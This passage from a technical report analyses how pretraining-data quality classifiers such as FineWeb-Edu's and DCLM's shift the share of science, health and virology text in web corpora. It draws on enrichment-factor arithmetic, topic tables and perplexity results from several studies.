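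However, this measurement is flawed because Gao's second classifier contrasted PubMed abstracts with almost the same kind of page that the filter was designed to select. A page about medicine could therefore count as less like an abstract just because it was more like OpenWebText. The fall in PubmedQA scores suggests that the filter did remove some useful biomedical text, but how much is uncertain.

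Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, compared several filters on the same pages. They collected 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page, sorted the sites into 50 topics according to how their owners described them, and scored one other page from each site. They then looked at which topics did best when each filter kept only its top tenth of pages. A topic that the filter treated neutrally would have a keep rate of 10%. For sites about research and universities, which made up 2.1% of the sample, the results were:

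| What the filter compares pages with | Keep rate | Share after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 26% | 5.5% |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText and books | 22% | 4.7% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | 22% | 4.7% |
| Wikipedia, using perplexity | 20% | 4.2% |
| OpenWebText2 | 16% | 3.4% |

All five filters favoured research sites, with enrichment factors from 1.6 to 2.6. The filters' other preferences also reflected their reference sets. For example, the Wikipedia classifier kept 33% of pages from people who called themselves sopranos, and the OpenWebText2 classifier kept 43% of pages from game developers.

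Unlike research sites, medical sites were among the ten most favoured topics under only one of the five filters, the one that used perplexity. That filter kept 16% of them, which raised their share from 2.0% to 3.1%. The ordinary Wikipedia classifier did not favour medical sites so strongly, and it gave some of its lowest scores to sites about insurance, care and dentistry. Both filters were trained on Wikipedia, so the method of comparison matters as well as the reference set.

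Rule-based cleaning can also slightly change the mix of pages. Lucy and colleagues tested a common set of rules about length, repetition and symbols, which removed 28% of pages from organisations and 26% of those from individuals, but only 21% of pages from medical sites.

Gao found that a filter based on OpenWebText2 reduced text resembling PubMed abstracts, while Lucy and colleagues found that one raised the share of research sites. Both findings could be true, because the research-site topic covers every discipline, and a university's website contains news, course pages and staff profiles as well as papers. Reddit users probably link to readable accounts of discoveries more often than to abstracts, so a filter trained on their links could favour a university's press releases over its virology papers. "Science" is therefore too broad a category for predicting how a filter will affect specialist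 biology.

Developers can also prevent a quality filter from changing the mix of topics. For the Olmo 3 models, the Allen Institute for AI sorted web pages into 24 topics and then divided each topic into 20 quality levels, which produced 480 groups, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). If a developer keeps the same fraction of each topic, every topic has an enrichment factor of 1, however strict the filter is. The Allen Institute also adjusted the mix of topics, but as a separate decision.

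Whether a quality filter upweights biomedical text therefore depends on how it defines quality. FineWeb-Edu's definition clearly favours science, which Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found among the highest-scoring of 26 subject areas. According to Wettig and colleagues, DCLM's definition changes the mix of topics less but has a broader effect on the mix of formats, such as tutorials and question-and-answer pages.

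## How much science and health text the classifiers add

Wettig and colleagues ran both classifiers on the same 200 billion tokens of web text. FineWeb-Edu's classifier nearly quadrupled the share of science and technology and more than doubled the share of health. DCLM's classifier doubled the share of science and technology but raised the share of health by only about a sixth. Each classifier kept only about one token in seven overall, so both still discarded most of the health text.

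### The enrichment factor

A short calculation shows why a topic's enrichment factor, its share after filtering divided by its share before, depends only on keep rates. Suppose that a corpus has T tokens, of which t are about science. A filter keeps a fraction K of the whole corpus and a fraction k of the science. Science then accounts for kt tokens out of KT, so

enrichment factor = (kt / KT) ÷ (t / T) = k / K

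The factor by which a filter multiplies a topic's share is the fraction of that topic it keeps divided by K, the fraction of all text it keeps, so the topic's size cancels out. A filter can keep at most all of a topic, so the factor can never exceed 1/K. Upstage's filter for Solar Open kept the top 50% of text, so it could at most double a topic's share. A filter that keeps 10% could multiply it by up to ten, so strict filters can change the mix far more. Weighted by each topic's share before filtering, the factors average exactly 1, so science can gain share only if other topics lose it.

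### The mix of topics

Wettig and colleagues gave every page one of 24 topics, such as Health or Travel, and one of 24 formats, such as Tutorial or Product Page. They trained two small classifiers to do this, first on a million labels from a cheaper model and then on labels for about 80,000 pages from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. To see what each quality classifier would select, they took its highest-scoring pages until they had enough for a training run of 29 billion tokens, or 14.5% of the corpus.

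The table gives shares of the text in tokens, with enrichment factors in brackets:

| Topic or format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu classifier | DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and Technology | 4.1% | 15.8% (3.8) | 8.4% (2.0) |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% (2.2) | 7.6% (1.2) |
| Knowledge Articles | 3.6% | 15.2% (4.2) | 6.9% (1.9) |
| Academic Writing | 2.7% | 9.7% (3.6) | 4.9% (1.8) |
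| Comment Sections | 8.3% | 4.4% (0.5) | 12.4% (1.5) |

The first two rows are topics and the other three are formats. Every page has one topic and one format, so an encyclopedia entry on asthma could count under both Health and Knowledge Articles.

Science and health together made up 10.6% of the corpus before filtering, 30.1% of the text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier selected, and 16.0% of the text that DCLM's classifier selected. Of the 24 topics, those that grew under FineWeb-Edu's classifier gained about 36 percentage points in total, and science and health account for more than half of that gain. The topics that grew under DCLM's classifier gained about 20 points in total, with only about a quarter coming from science and health. Politics gained slightly more than science did under DCLM's classifier.

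FineWeb-Edu's classifier increased history by the largest factor of any topic, quadrupling its share to 9.0%. Religion rose too, from 4.8% to 8.1%. The largest losses were in entertainment, which fell from 8.1% to 1.6%, and sports, which fell from 7.3% to 1.5%. DCLM's classifier also cut the share of sports, by half, but it slightly increased entertainment and raised games from 3.0% to 4.7%. It reduced the education and jobs topic from 5.5% to 3.5%, while FineWeb-Edu's raised it to 8.7%.

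These shares depend on automatic labels. Wettig and colleagues found that the small topic classifier agreed with the large model on 93.5% of pages, counting only the 86% of pages on which the large model was at least 75% confident. Labelling errors mix pages from other topics into each category, which probably makes the factors look closer to 1 than they are. The categories are also too broad for either factor to be used as an estimate for virology. Science and Technology includes mathematics as well as the natural sciences, and a page about a virus could fall under either that heading or Health.

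### The mix of formats

FineWeb-Edu's classifier favoured Knowledge Articles even more strongly than science. This fits Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's finding that rewriting a page in the style of Wikipedia raises its score. Topic and format are almost independent in this corpus. Wettig and colleagues put their overlap at about 0.10, where 0 means none and 1 means complete. The growth in Knowledge Articles therefore can't be just a by-product of the growth in science, so the classifier must be selecting for both.

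The increase in Academic Writing is more surprising, because Penedo and colleagues worded their prompt to stop Llama 3 from favouring highly technical pages. The wording may have limited the increase, but it didn't prevent one. Part of the explanation could be that Wettig and colleagues kept 14.5% of their corpus, while FineWeb-Edu contains only about 9% of FineWeb. Their looser cutoff would have let in more pages that score around 3, where the rubric puts advanced material.

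FineWeb-Edu's classifier nearly halved the share of Comment Sections, while DCLM's raised it by half. DCLM's classifier was trained partly on answers from a Reddit forum, so one would expect it to favor conversational text. It also more than tripled the share of question-and-answer forums, from 0.8% to 2.6%, and nearly tripled that of creative writing, from 1.9% to 5.4%. Both classifiers cut the share of product pages, from 11.5% to 4.1% with FineWeb-Edu's and to 2.8% with DCLM's.

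### From shares to keep rates

Because the enrichment factor is a ratio of keep rates, multiplying it by the overall keep rate gives the fraction of each topic that survived. For science under FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the calculation is

keep rate = (15.8 / 4.1) × 14.5% ≈ 56%

The same calculation for the other rows gives:

| Text | Kept by FineWeb-Edu's classifier | Kept by DCLM's classifier |
|---|---|---|
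| Whole corpus | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Science and Technology | 56% | 30% |
| Health | 32% | 17% |
| Knowledge Articles | 61% | 28% |
| Academic Writing | 52% | 26% |
| Comment Sections | 8% | 22% |

FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept more than half of the science text but less than a third of the health text. Much of the health text on the web presumably comes from clinics, insurers and supplement sellers, and promotional pages score low on the rubric. DCLM's classifier kept 17% of the health text, close to the share it kept overall.

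### Share, amount and exposure

A filter can raise health text's share of the corpus, but it can't raise the absolute amount, because it only removes pages. Whether a model sees more health text in training depends on how long the developers train and what data they would have used instead.

The shares above translate into these amounts:

| Text | Science and Technology | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus (200 billion tokens) | 8.2 billion | 13.0 billion |
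| Random selection (29 billion) | 1.2 billion | 1.9 billion |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier's selection (29 billion) | 4.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| DCLM classifier's selection (29 billion) | 2.4 billion | 2.2 billion |

FineWeb-Edu's classifier removed nearly 9 billion tokens of health text. But a developer with a budget of 29 billion training tokens would more than double the amount of health text a model trains on by using the filtered text instead of a random sample of the unfiltered text. For any fixed budget, the ratio between the two amounts equals the enrichment factor.

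If a developer instead trained on 200 billion tokens, one pass through the unfiltered corpus would expose the model to 13.0 billion tokens of health text. One pass through the FineWeb-Edu selection would provide only 4.1 billion. Almost seven passes through that selection would use the full 200 billion tokens and raise the exposure to nearly 29 billion, but all of it would be the same 4.1 billion tokens repeated. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *CuraWeb* that a few repetitions do little harm but that the benefit falls sharply after many. Exposure that comes mainly from repetition therefore probably adds less knowledge than the token count suggests.

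Small and medium-sized training runs are closer to the first case. FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens, and a developer who trains on one trillion will use only a small part of it, so the choice between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu determines how much science and health text the model is trained on. Runs of ten trillion tokens or more would go through FineWeb-Edu many times, so their developers have to loosen the filter or add other sources, and either choice can offset the enrichment.

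Medical datasets show the same difference between share and amount. *Essential-Web v1.0* reports that applying DCLM's classifier at the cutoff DCLM used shrinks a collection of scientific medical pages from 433 billion tokens to 205 billion.

That is a keep rate of 47%, far above the 10% that DCLM kept overall. But *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) limits the collection to academic, reference and similar pages that show some reasoning and high technical correctness. Such pages would naturally pass more often than ordinary health pages. In the experiment by Wettig and colleagues, DCLM's classifier kept only 17% of ordinary health pages.

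### Other measurements of the shift

CuraWeb is a 2-trillion-token corpus designed to preserve variety as well as quality. Li and colleagues compared it with other corpora by sorting 50 million documents from each into 26 categories. In the released FineWeb-Edu, 19.01% of documents were about science and 17.59% about health. The three largest categories made up 48.2% of FineWeb-Edu and 26.5% of CuraWeb.

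They also calculated the entropy of each corpus, which measures how evenly the documents are spread over the categories:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of each category. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally common categories that would be just as varied, which is easier to interpret:

| Corpus | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of equal categories |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.44 | 21.7 |
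| DCLM | 4.31 | 19.8 |
| CuraWeb | 4.30 | 19.6 |
| Dolma 3 (the corpus for Olmo 3) | 4.09 | 17.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.73 | 13.3 |

DCLM is nearly as varied as Common Crawl, while FineWeb-Edu is much more concentrated. Wettig and colleagues likewise found that FineWeb-Edu's classifier changes the mix of topics more than DCLM's does. When Li and colleagues used 105 narrower categories, DCLM was slightly more varied than Common Crawl.

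The CuraWeb figures are higher than those of Wettig and colleagues, at 19.0% against 15.8% for science and 17.6% against 14.3% for health, but the two sets aren't directly comparable. They use different categories. Li and colleagues adapted theirs from Google's advertising system, which has separate headings for computers and for pets and animals but none for history, so the history pages that FineWeb-Edu favours must appear under other headings. The released dataset also has a stricter cutoff than the 14.5% selection, and the two corpora were cleaned differently before the classifier ran.

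Li and colleagues also counted documents, while Wettig and colleagues counted tokens. Suppose 20 of 100 documents are about science and average 1,500 tokens, while the other 80 average 1,000. Science is then 20% of the documents but 27% of the tokens. For these reasons, dividing CuraWeb's 19.01% by the 4.1% that Wettig and colleagues found before filtering would not give a meaningful enrichment factor.

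Data from CuraWeb suggests that a corpus's share of science is an unreliable proxy for its share of biology. Li and colleagues report that CuraWeb has a larger share of biological sciences than any corpus they compared it with, including FineWeb-Edu. Only 7.83% of CuraWeb is about science of any kind, so biology must make up less than 7.83% of FineWeb-Edu, or at most about two-fifths of its science.

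Even CuraWeb's more balanced method favoured health. Its last step sampled pages partly by their scores for knowledge, education, practical help and reasoning. Arts and entertainment was the largest category before that step, at 9.32%, and health was the largest afterwards, at 9.11%. Pages on health conditions were among those the sampling boosted most.

Penedo and colleagues compared the topics in FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu without defining them in advance. They converted 50,000 samples from each dataset into embeddings, used a clustering algorithm to find the 100 densest groups of similar texts, and had Llama 3.1 name the groups. They identify education, learning and teaching as one of the main groups that gained share in FineWeb-Edu, and history, culture and politics as the other. Business, entertainment and travel were among the topics that lost share.

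The summary by Penedo and colleagues emphasizes history, which matches the results of Wettig and colleagues. It omits science and health, but this doesn't contradict the increases in those topics, because Penedo and colleagues charted only changes of at least 0.5 percentage points. A cell biology cluster that grew from 0.1% to 0.5% of the corpus would have an enrichment factor of 5 but wouldn't appear in the chart. Clustering can easily divide a broad field such as science into many small groups like this one.

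Their perplexity tests give indirect evidence about what models learn from the change. They compared a model trained on FineWeb-Edu with one trained on the same number of tokens from FineWeb. The FineWeb-Edu model predicted Wikipedia's biology articles better (a perplexity of 10.2 against 12.7, where lower is better). It also did better on public health (11.8 against 12.8) but worse on human medicine (13.4 against 12.0). More exposure to biology could explain the biology result, but so could FineWeb-Edu's resemblance to Wikipedia. The FineWeb-Edu model also did better on articles about the performing arts, and there is no obvious reason why the filter would favour that subject.

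An older study suggests that science and health also score well under other definitions of quality. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) trained their own classifiers and applied them to more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots. Science was among the rarest subjects, but science, health and law had the largest proportions of high-quality pages. Filtering by those ratings would have raised the share of all three. But FineWeb-Edu's classifier reduced the share of crime and law text from 3.1% to 2.2%, so whether a filter favors legal text depends on the definition of quality.

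The pattern only partly holds in other languages. Negoiță and colleagues scored Romanian web pages with FineWeb-Edu's rubric, using a cutoff of 3.5, and classified them by the topics of Wettig and colleagues. The filtered Romanian text contained much less science and more finance and food than filtered English text. Food's share was similar in both languages before filtering, but filtering raised it in Romanian and lowered it in English.

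The rubric was the same, so something else must explain the difference. Gemma 3, not Llama 3, rated the Romanian pages, and Romanian food pages may be more instructive than English ones. Errors in the topic labels could also contribute, since Gemma 3 matched a human annotator's choice of topic on only 69 of 100 test pages. An enrichment factor measured on English text is therefore a poor guide to other languages, even when the scoring rules are identical. The starting shares can also differ, although medical pages seem to be a minority everywhere. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does the Signal Live?* that medical pages made up less than 10% of each of three French sources.

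Negoiță and colleagues report that the Romanian filter also reduced the share of preschool and primary material and increased the share of more advanced text. Before filtering, more than 80% of the pages were at primary or middle-school level, and only about 1% were above high school level. The shift occurred even though the rubric gives its highest scores to pages for young learners. Simple pages on the web are often simple because they contain little information, and such pages score low on the rubric.

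### Several filters in a row

When developers apply one filter after another, as Grigorev did for IMU-1, the enrichment factors multiply, provided that the second factor is for text that has already passed the first filter. Nobody has published such a factor for DCLM text filtered with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, but Wettig and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate.

Assume that, within each topic, a page's chance of passing one filter doesn't depend on whether it passed the other. Each topic's share after both filters is then proportional to

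s × E₁ × E₂

where s is its original share and E₁ and E₂ are its two enrichment factors. Dividing each product by the total for all 24 topics makes the shares add up to 100%. The result is about 26% for science and technology, well above the 15.8% that FineWeb-Edu's classifier produces by itself.

Applying both classifiers would give health a share of about 13%, slightly below the 14.3% from FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone. The share falls because DCLM's classifier favours health only slightly and favours other topics more, above all science. Adding a second filter that favours a topic therefore doesn't necessarily increase its share further. The real figures will differ because the two classifiers overlap partly in which pages they rate highly.

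Raising the cutoff of a single classifier can have a similar effect. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 science pages and 9,000 others. Of the science pages, 400 score at least 3 and 100 score at least 4. Of the others, 600 score at least 3 and 60 score at least 4. Science makes up 10% of the full corpus, 40% of the pages kept with a cutoff of 3, and 62.5% of those kept with a cutoff of 4. Meanwhile, the number of science pages falls from 1,000 to 400 to 100.

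The numbers are invented, but the loss of text at higher cutoffs is just as steep in practice. Raising the cutoff from 3 to 4 reduced the Romanian corpus from 15.2 billion tokens to 2.7 billion. A stricter cutoff can also disadvantage part of a topic. Under FineWeb-Edu's rubric, a cutoff of 4 would favour school science over university science.

Developers who tighten their filters usually do so late in training, which limits how much science text this adds overall. If a model is trained on 900 billion tokens that are 10% science and then 100 billion that are 25% science, the total includes 115 billion tokens of science, compared with 100 billion if the mix had stayed the same. But the extra science comes at the end, when text can have a larger effect on what the model retains.

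Developers often change their other data sources when they change a classifier's cutoff. When Grigorev raised the educational cutoff for the second stage of IMU-1's training, the pool of filtered DCLM text shrank from 27.0 billion tokens to 5.1 billion, or from 36% of all the available text to 11%. The stricter cutoff may well have increased the share of science within this smaller pool of web text. But Grigorev also added 2.4 billion tokens of arXiv papers and doubled the pool of science questions to 2.1 billion tokens, so much of any increase in science during that stage probably came from sources he chose directly.

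## Which kinds of biology are kept, and what is known about virology

FineWeb-Edu's classifier more than doubles the share of health text and nearly quadruples that of science and technology, but both categories are broader than virology. "Health" covers diet advice, clinic websites and supplement shops as well as infectious disease, and "Science and Technology" includes mathematics. Virology's share probably rises too, at least for introductory material, but this is an inference. Studies of these datasets report counts of topics, formats and words, but none compares the number of pages about viruses before and after filtering.

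### From a topic to a subtopic

The arithmetic for topics also works for parts of topics. Suppose that a filter keeps a fraction K of the whole corpus, k of the health text and v of the virology text within it. Virology's enrichment factor is then

v / K = (k / K) × (v / k)

The first term on the right is the enrichment factor for health. The second is virology's relative keep rate, which is how often the filter keeps virology text compared with health text overall. In Wettig and colleagues' experiment, FineWeb-Edu's classifier multiplied the share of health text by 2.2. Virology text classed as health therefore also became a larger share of the data, unless the classifier kept it at less than 1/2.2, or about 45%, of the average rate for health text.

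The break-even point differs by topic and classifier. These figures come from the shares themselves, not the rounded factors:

| Topic | Classifier | Enrichment factor | Break-even relative keep rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and Technology | FineWeb-Edu | 3.8 | 26% |
| Health | FineWeb-Edu | 2.2 | 45% |
| Science and Technology | DCLM | 2.0 | 49% |
| Health | DCLM | 1.2 | 86% |

Virology could gain share under FineWeb-Edu's classifier even if its pages were kept at a much lower rate than the rest of their topic. Under DCLM's classifier, virology pages in the Health topic would gain share only if they were kept at close to the average rate for health pages.

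Some virology pages fall under Health and others under Science and Technology. The factor for virology as a whole is the average of the factors for these two groups, weighted by how much text each group contained before filtering. If 60% of the virology text had a factor of 2 and 40% had a factor of 3, the overall factor would be 2.4.

A topic's factor is only limited evidence of how the classifier treats a small subject within that topic. If virology made up 1% of health text, the classifier could discard all the virology pages and the factor for health would fall only from about 2.20 to 2.18.

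Virology also has parts of its own. Suppose that four-fifths of the virology on the web is introductory and one-fifth is specialist, and that a filter keeps 10% of the corpus overall:

| Text | Keep rate | Enrichment factor |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory virology | 30% | 3.0 |
| Specialist virology | 5% | 0.5 |
| All virology | 25% | 2.5 |

The keep rates are invented, but they show that virology's share could more than double while the share of specialist virology halved. Even an accurate single figure for virology as a whole would not reveal this difference.

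### A school rubric and specialist pages

FineWeb-Edu's rubric favours clear exposition, which helps many virology pages, but it was written for schools and limits advanced pages to 3 points out of 5. This limit is less of a penalty than it sounds, because most web pages score much lower than 3.

Hugging Face's test results for the classifier make it possible to estimate the effect. The classifier kept 7.5% of all the test pages, but 55% of those that Llama 3 had rated 3. If virology pages follow the same pattern, a set of advanced pages that all earned a 3 would have an enrichment factor of about 7. Pages rated 2 passed 7% of the time, so they would roughly hold their share. Even if most virology pages earned only 1 point, the subject would hold its share as long as about 13% of them earned a 3:

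0.13 × 55% + 0.87 × 0.3% ≈ 7.5%

The greater risk to specialist text is a rating below 3, which a research abstract could easily get. But academic writing as a whole gained share in Wettig and colleagues' experiment, so many scholarly pages must have passed. The calculation also assumes that the classifier makes the same errors on virology as on other subjects, which may not be true.

Li and colleagues, who developed CuraWeb, offer some weak evidence on the other side. They argue that filters like FineWeb-Edu's remove rare knowledge from a corpus. In samples of 50 million documents from each dataset, they found 3.2 million distinct n-grams (short sequences of words) in FineWeb-Edu and 4.7 million in DCLM. The two samples were almost the same length. The lower count might reflect a loss of technical terms, but losing product names, slang and misspellings would also reduce it.

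### How well the models predict biology text

A model trained on more text about a subject should usually predict new text on it better, so the perplexity tests of FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu by Penedo and colleagues offer a clue about biology. Their models had 1.7 billion parameters, and the formula for perplexity is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were always choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Dividing one model's perplexity by another's shows how much more probability the second model gave to the correct tokens, on (geometric) average. The last column of the table gives this change:

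| Test text | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, biology | 12.7 | 10.2 | +24% |
| Wikipedia, physical sciences | 13.1 | 10.6 | +23% |
| Wikipedia, nutrition | 10.1 | 8.5 | +19% |
| Wikipedia, public health | 12.8 | 11.8 | +9% |
| Wikipedia, health science | 11.5 | 11.0 | +5% |
| Wikipedia, human medicine | 12.0 | 13.4 | −11% |
| Wikipedia, exercise | 11.9 | 14.0 | −15% |
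| Wikipedia, general sample | 12.0 | 12.2 | −2% |
| Academic papers | 12.2 | 10.2 | +19% |
| General web pages | 14.5 | 18.3 | −21% |

The classifier's preference for Wikipedia's style can't alone explain the 24% improvement on biology. The FineWeb-Edu models did slightly worse than the FineWeb models on the general sample of Wikipedia, and only slightly better on a second general sample (8.6 against 8.7). The gain also isn't specific to biology, since the physical sciences improved by almost the same amount.

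The medical results are mixed, with a clear loss on human medicine. The published row for health and fitness as a whole repeats the human medicine figures exactly, so it isn't a second result. FineWeb-Edu has the larger share of health text, so a shortage of such text can't explain the loss. One possible reason is that the classifier discards many pages from hospitals, clinics and drug sellers, which share vocabulary with encyclopedia articles on medicine.

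Wikipedia articles about viruses could belong under biology, where the models improved, or under human medicine, where they got worse, so the results don't settle the question for virology. The results also measure how well a model predicts wording, which is related to knowledge of a subject but not the same as it. Penedo and colleagues left any test passages in the training data because they wanted to see how well each dataset covered each subject. If FineWeb-Edu contains more copies of Wikipedia's biology articles, some of the gain could come from memorization.

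### Which medical pages score well

Huang and colleagues studied the subjects within health text in much more detail. They work at Doctolib, a French company that runs a medical booking service, and they wanted training text for encoders, which are models that analyse text instead of writing it. They used an existing classifier to find the health pages in three French collections and trained another to sort those pages into 15 subdomains. The table shows six of these, as percentages of each collection's health documents:

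| Subdomain | Web pages | PDFs | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health and policy | 21.9% | 29.9% | 13.9% |
| Patient education and lifestyle | 19.9% | 8.7% | 3.6% |
| Commercial and promotional | 14.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| Wellness, supplements and alternative medicine | 7.4% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Clinical guidelines | 3.3% | 9.1% | 13.0% |
| Biomedical and mechanistic science | 2.7% | 2.8% | 23.9% |

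Only 2.7% of the health pages on the French web were about biomedical science, which includes laboratory research and the mechanisms of disease. Commercial pages were five times as common. An average for "Health" therefore mostly reflects a filter's results on advice, policy and advertising.

Even these 15 categories don't isolate virology. A page about a virus could count as biomedical science, but a page on an outbreak would go under public health, one on a vaccine trial under drugs, and one on flu symptoms under patient education. The subdomain classifier is also imperfect, with F1 scores of 0.70 for biomedical science and 0.85 for public health when measured against labels from a large language model.

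Huang and colleagues also gave each page an educational score from 0 to 5. They adapted FineWeb-Edu's rubric but changed its audience from schoolchildren to medical students and health professionals. Their criteria reward specialised content and expert synthesis, so advanced pages face no upper limit. They present the scores for individual subdomains only as a chart, but they give word counts for five biomedical and clinical subdomains combined: biomedical science, clinical cases, clinical guidelines, drugs and trials, and medical devices. These counts show what happened to that group when they kept only web pages with scores of 4 or more:

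| French health text from the web | Words before | Words after | Keep rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical and clinical subdomains | 1.2 billion | 0.59 billion | 49% |
| Other health text | 6.0 billion | 1.0 billion | 17% |
| All health text | 7.2 billion | 1.6 billion | 22% |

The group's share of health text rose from 17% to 37%, so its relative keep rate was about 2.2. A school rubric would surely score these pages lower than a medical one, but the group would lose share of a whole corpus under FineWeb-Edu's classifier only if its relative keep rate fell below 0.45, about a fifth of that value. This comparison is rough because the languages, raters and cutoffs differ, and the group covers much more than virology. It still suggests that the share of biomedical text as a whole is unlikely to fall.

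However, high-scoring text doesn't always use specialised language. Huang and colleagues measured medical-term density, the fraction of a page's characters that belong to medical terms. Pages with a density of at least 10% contained 35% of all the words and 58% of the words in the high-scoring text. The other 42% of the high-scoring text came from pages with few medical terms, even though the rubric was designed for professionals.

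The difference mattered for their encoders, which they tested on tasks such as finding disease names in clinical text. They compared training sets by how often a model trained on one beat models trained on the others. Models trained on text with high educational scores won 40% of these comparisons, compared with 45% for unfiltered health text and 66% for text with a medical-term density of at least 0.1. Combining the educational and density filters gave the highest rate, 69%. By another measure, which accounts for the size of the differences, educational filtering did improve on unfiltered text. Encoders that look for medical terms need different training data from models that generate text, but the results suggest that educational value is a poor substitute for specialised content.

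Much specialist text is also in PDFs, which neither FineWeb-Edu nor DCLM includes. Among the French health documents, 36% of PDFs scored 4 or more, compared with 16% of web pages. The PDFs were far fewer but much longer, and totaled 7.2 billion words, compared with 12.0 billion for the web pages. The percentage of biomedical science was hardly higher in the French PDFs than in the web pages. It may be higher in English PDFs, since scientists publish mostly in English.

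### Scientific medical pages under DCLM's classifier

DCLM's classifier kept 47% of the tokens in the scientific medical collection from *Essential-Web v1.0*, which is the best evidence about this classifier. Each document in the collection needed two subject labels, one for medicine and the other for medicine or another science, such as biology or chemistry. The collection should therefore be closer to virology than "Health" is, although no figure for virology is available.

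The classifier kept 35% of the documents (81.2 million of 235 million). This was lower than the share of tokens it kept, because the kept documents were longer, averaging about 2,500 tokens compared with about 1,500 for the discarded ones.

The result was almost the same for a broader collection of science, engineering, medical and computing pages, where the classifier kept 34% of documents and 52% of tokens. But in Wettig and colleagues' experiment, it kept science text at nearly twice the rate of health text. That gap nearly closes when the selection leaves out promotional and personal pages, so the classifier probably does not score pages much lower for being about medicine. Health text scores low on average because so many health pages are promotional. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two collections overlap and had different rules for including pages.

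*Essential-Web v1.0* also tested how training on the selected medical text affects a model's scores. It started with a 2.3-billion-parameter model already trained on DCLM and compared the effects of a final 80 billion tokens from each of several datasets. On six medical and biological parts of MMLU, the model scored 31.0% after more DCLM text, 29.5% after the scientific medical collection, and 39.2% after the part of that collection that DCLM's classifier had kept. On PubMedQA, which asks questions about research abstracts, the scores in the same order were 70.6%, 67.0% and 68.6%, and the differences were small compared with the margin of error.

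The classifier selected medical text that helped with exam questions but didn't clearly help with questions about research. This fits its training on popular explanations. The six MMLU parts cover anatomy, genetics, clinical knowledge, college biology, and college and professional medicine. They don't include MMLU's virology section, so the result doesn't directly measure performance on questions about viruses.

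### What a direct count would require

Several projects have come close to measuring the amount of virology. Li and colleagues have a category for biological sciences, but no narrower one for viruses. They also compare how much high-quality text each corpus retains in computer science, programming, mathematics and physics, but not in biology. Huang and colleagues trained a program to find medical terms, including the names of viruses, bacteria and other organisms. These names made up 2,348 of the 69,755 terms in their 10,000 test documents, or about 3%, but they don't report how that share changes with educational score. O'Brien and colleagues measured how much DCLM text their hazard filter flagged, but have no matching figure for unfiltered pages.

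A researcher could use existing data to measure how much virology DCLM's classifier keeps. *Essential-Web v1.0* labels 23.6 billion documents by subject and records the score that DCLM's classifier gave each one. The subject labels are numbers modelled on the Dewey Decimal library system, in which 57 is biology, 579 is microorganisms (including viruses) and 61 is medicine. The researcher could compare the share of documents on microorganisms that score above DCLM's cutoff with the share for all documents. Another label gives the education needed to understand each document, from a general audience to graduate level, so the same count could separate introductory from specialist virology. For FineWeb-Edu, the researcher would first have to run its classifier on a sample of the documents.

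The sample wouldn't need to be very large. Suppose that one page in 1,000 is about virology. A random sample of a million pages would contain about 1,000 such pages. If a filter kept 20% of them, the standard error would be

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

If the overall keep rate were 10%, the enrichment factor would be 2, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.25. That is precise enough to distinguish a large rise from no change.

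Labelling errors are a bigger problem. *Essential-Web v1.0* measures the reliability of its labels with a version of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance, so a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The labels were compared with those from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 2,017 random documents. Kappa was 0.88 for the first digit of the subject number, 0.81 for the first two and 0.63 for all three. The labels can therefore separate biology from medicine fairly well, but they are less reliable at three digits, where microorganisms have their own number. A page about measles could also reasonably go under microorganisms, public health or diseases, so counting the pages under one number would miss part of the subject.

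For a rare subject, even a few wrong labels can hide much of the change. Suppose virology is 0.1% of a corpus and a filter triples its share to 0.3%. Suppose also that the labelling program recognises 80% of virology pages but mislabels 0.1% of all other pages as virology. The measured share would be about 0.18% before filtering and 0.34% after, so it would appear to grow by a factor of 1.9 instead of 3. A researcher could correct for this by checking by hand a few hundred of the pages labelled as virology, before and after filtering, to estimate how many are really about viruses.

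## Why filters tuned on benchmarks favour science and health

Developers choose quality filters largely by how well models trained on the filtered text score on standard tests (benchmarks). Many of these tests cover science and medicine, so developers tend to choose filters that keep more text on those subjects. Experiments that use test scores to identify which topics help strongly support this explanation for science, but for health the result depends on which tests the developers use.

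### Choosing filters by test scores

A developer builds one version of the corpus with each candidate filter, trains a small model on each version, and gives all the models the same tests. The filter whose model scores best becomes the starting point for the next round of changes. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models this way while building the FineWeb datasets. The models had 1.71 billion parameters and were identical except for their training data. For most filter comparisons, they trained each model on about 28 billion tokens. Because scores vary by chance, they trained two models on different random samples of each version and compared the average scores.

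Penedo and colleagues used eight tests. MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA mostly cover school and academic knowledge, while HellaSwag, PIQA and three others cover common sense. The selection criteria concerned reliability rather than subject matter. Small models had to beat random guessing on a test, improve steadily during training, and get similar scores when trained on different samples of the same data.

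The scores also influenced which filters they tried. When models trained on C4, an older dataset, did better on HellaSwag, they tested C4's cleaning rules and adopted all but one, which deleted about 30% of the text. DCLM's developers also chose their reference set by test scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) argues that benchmarks implicitly guide progress as well as measure it.

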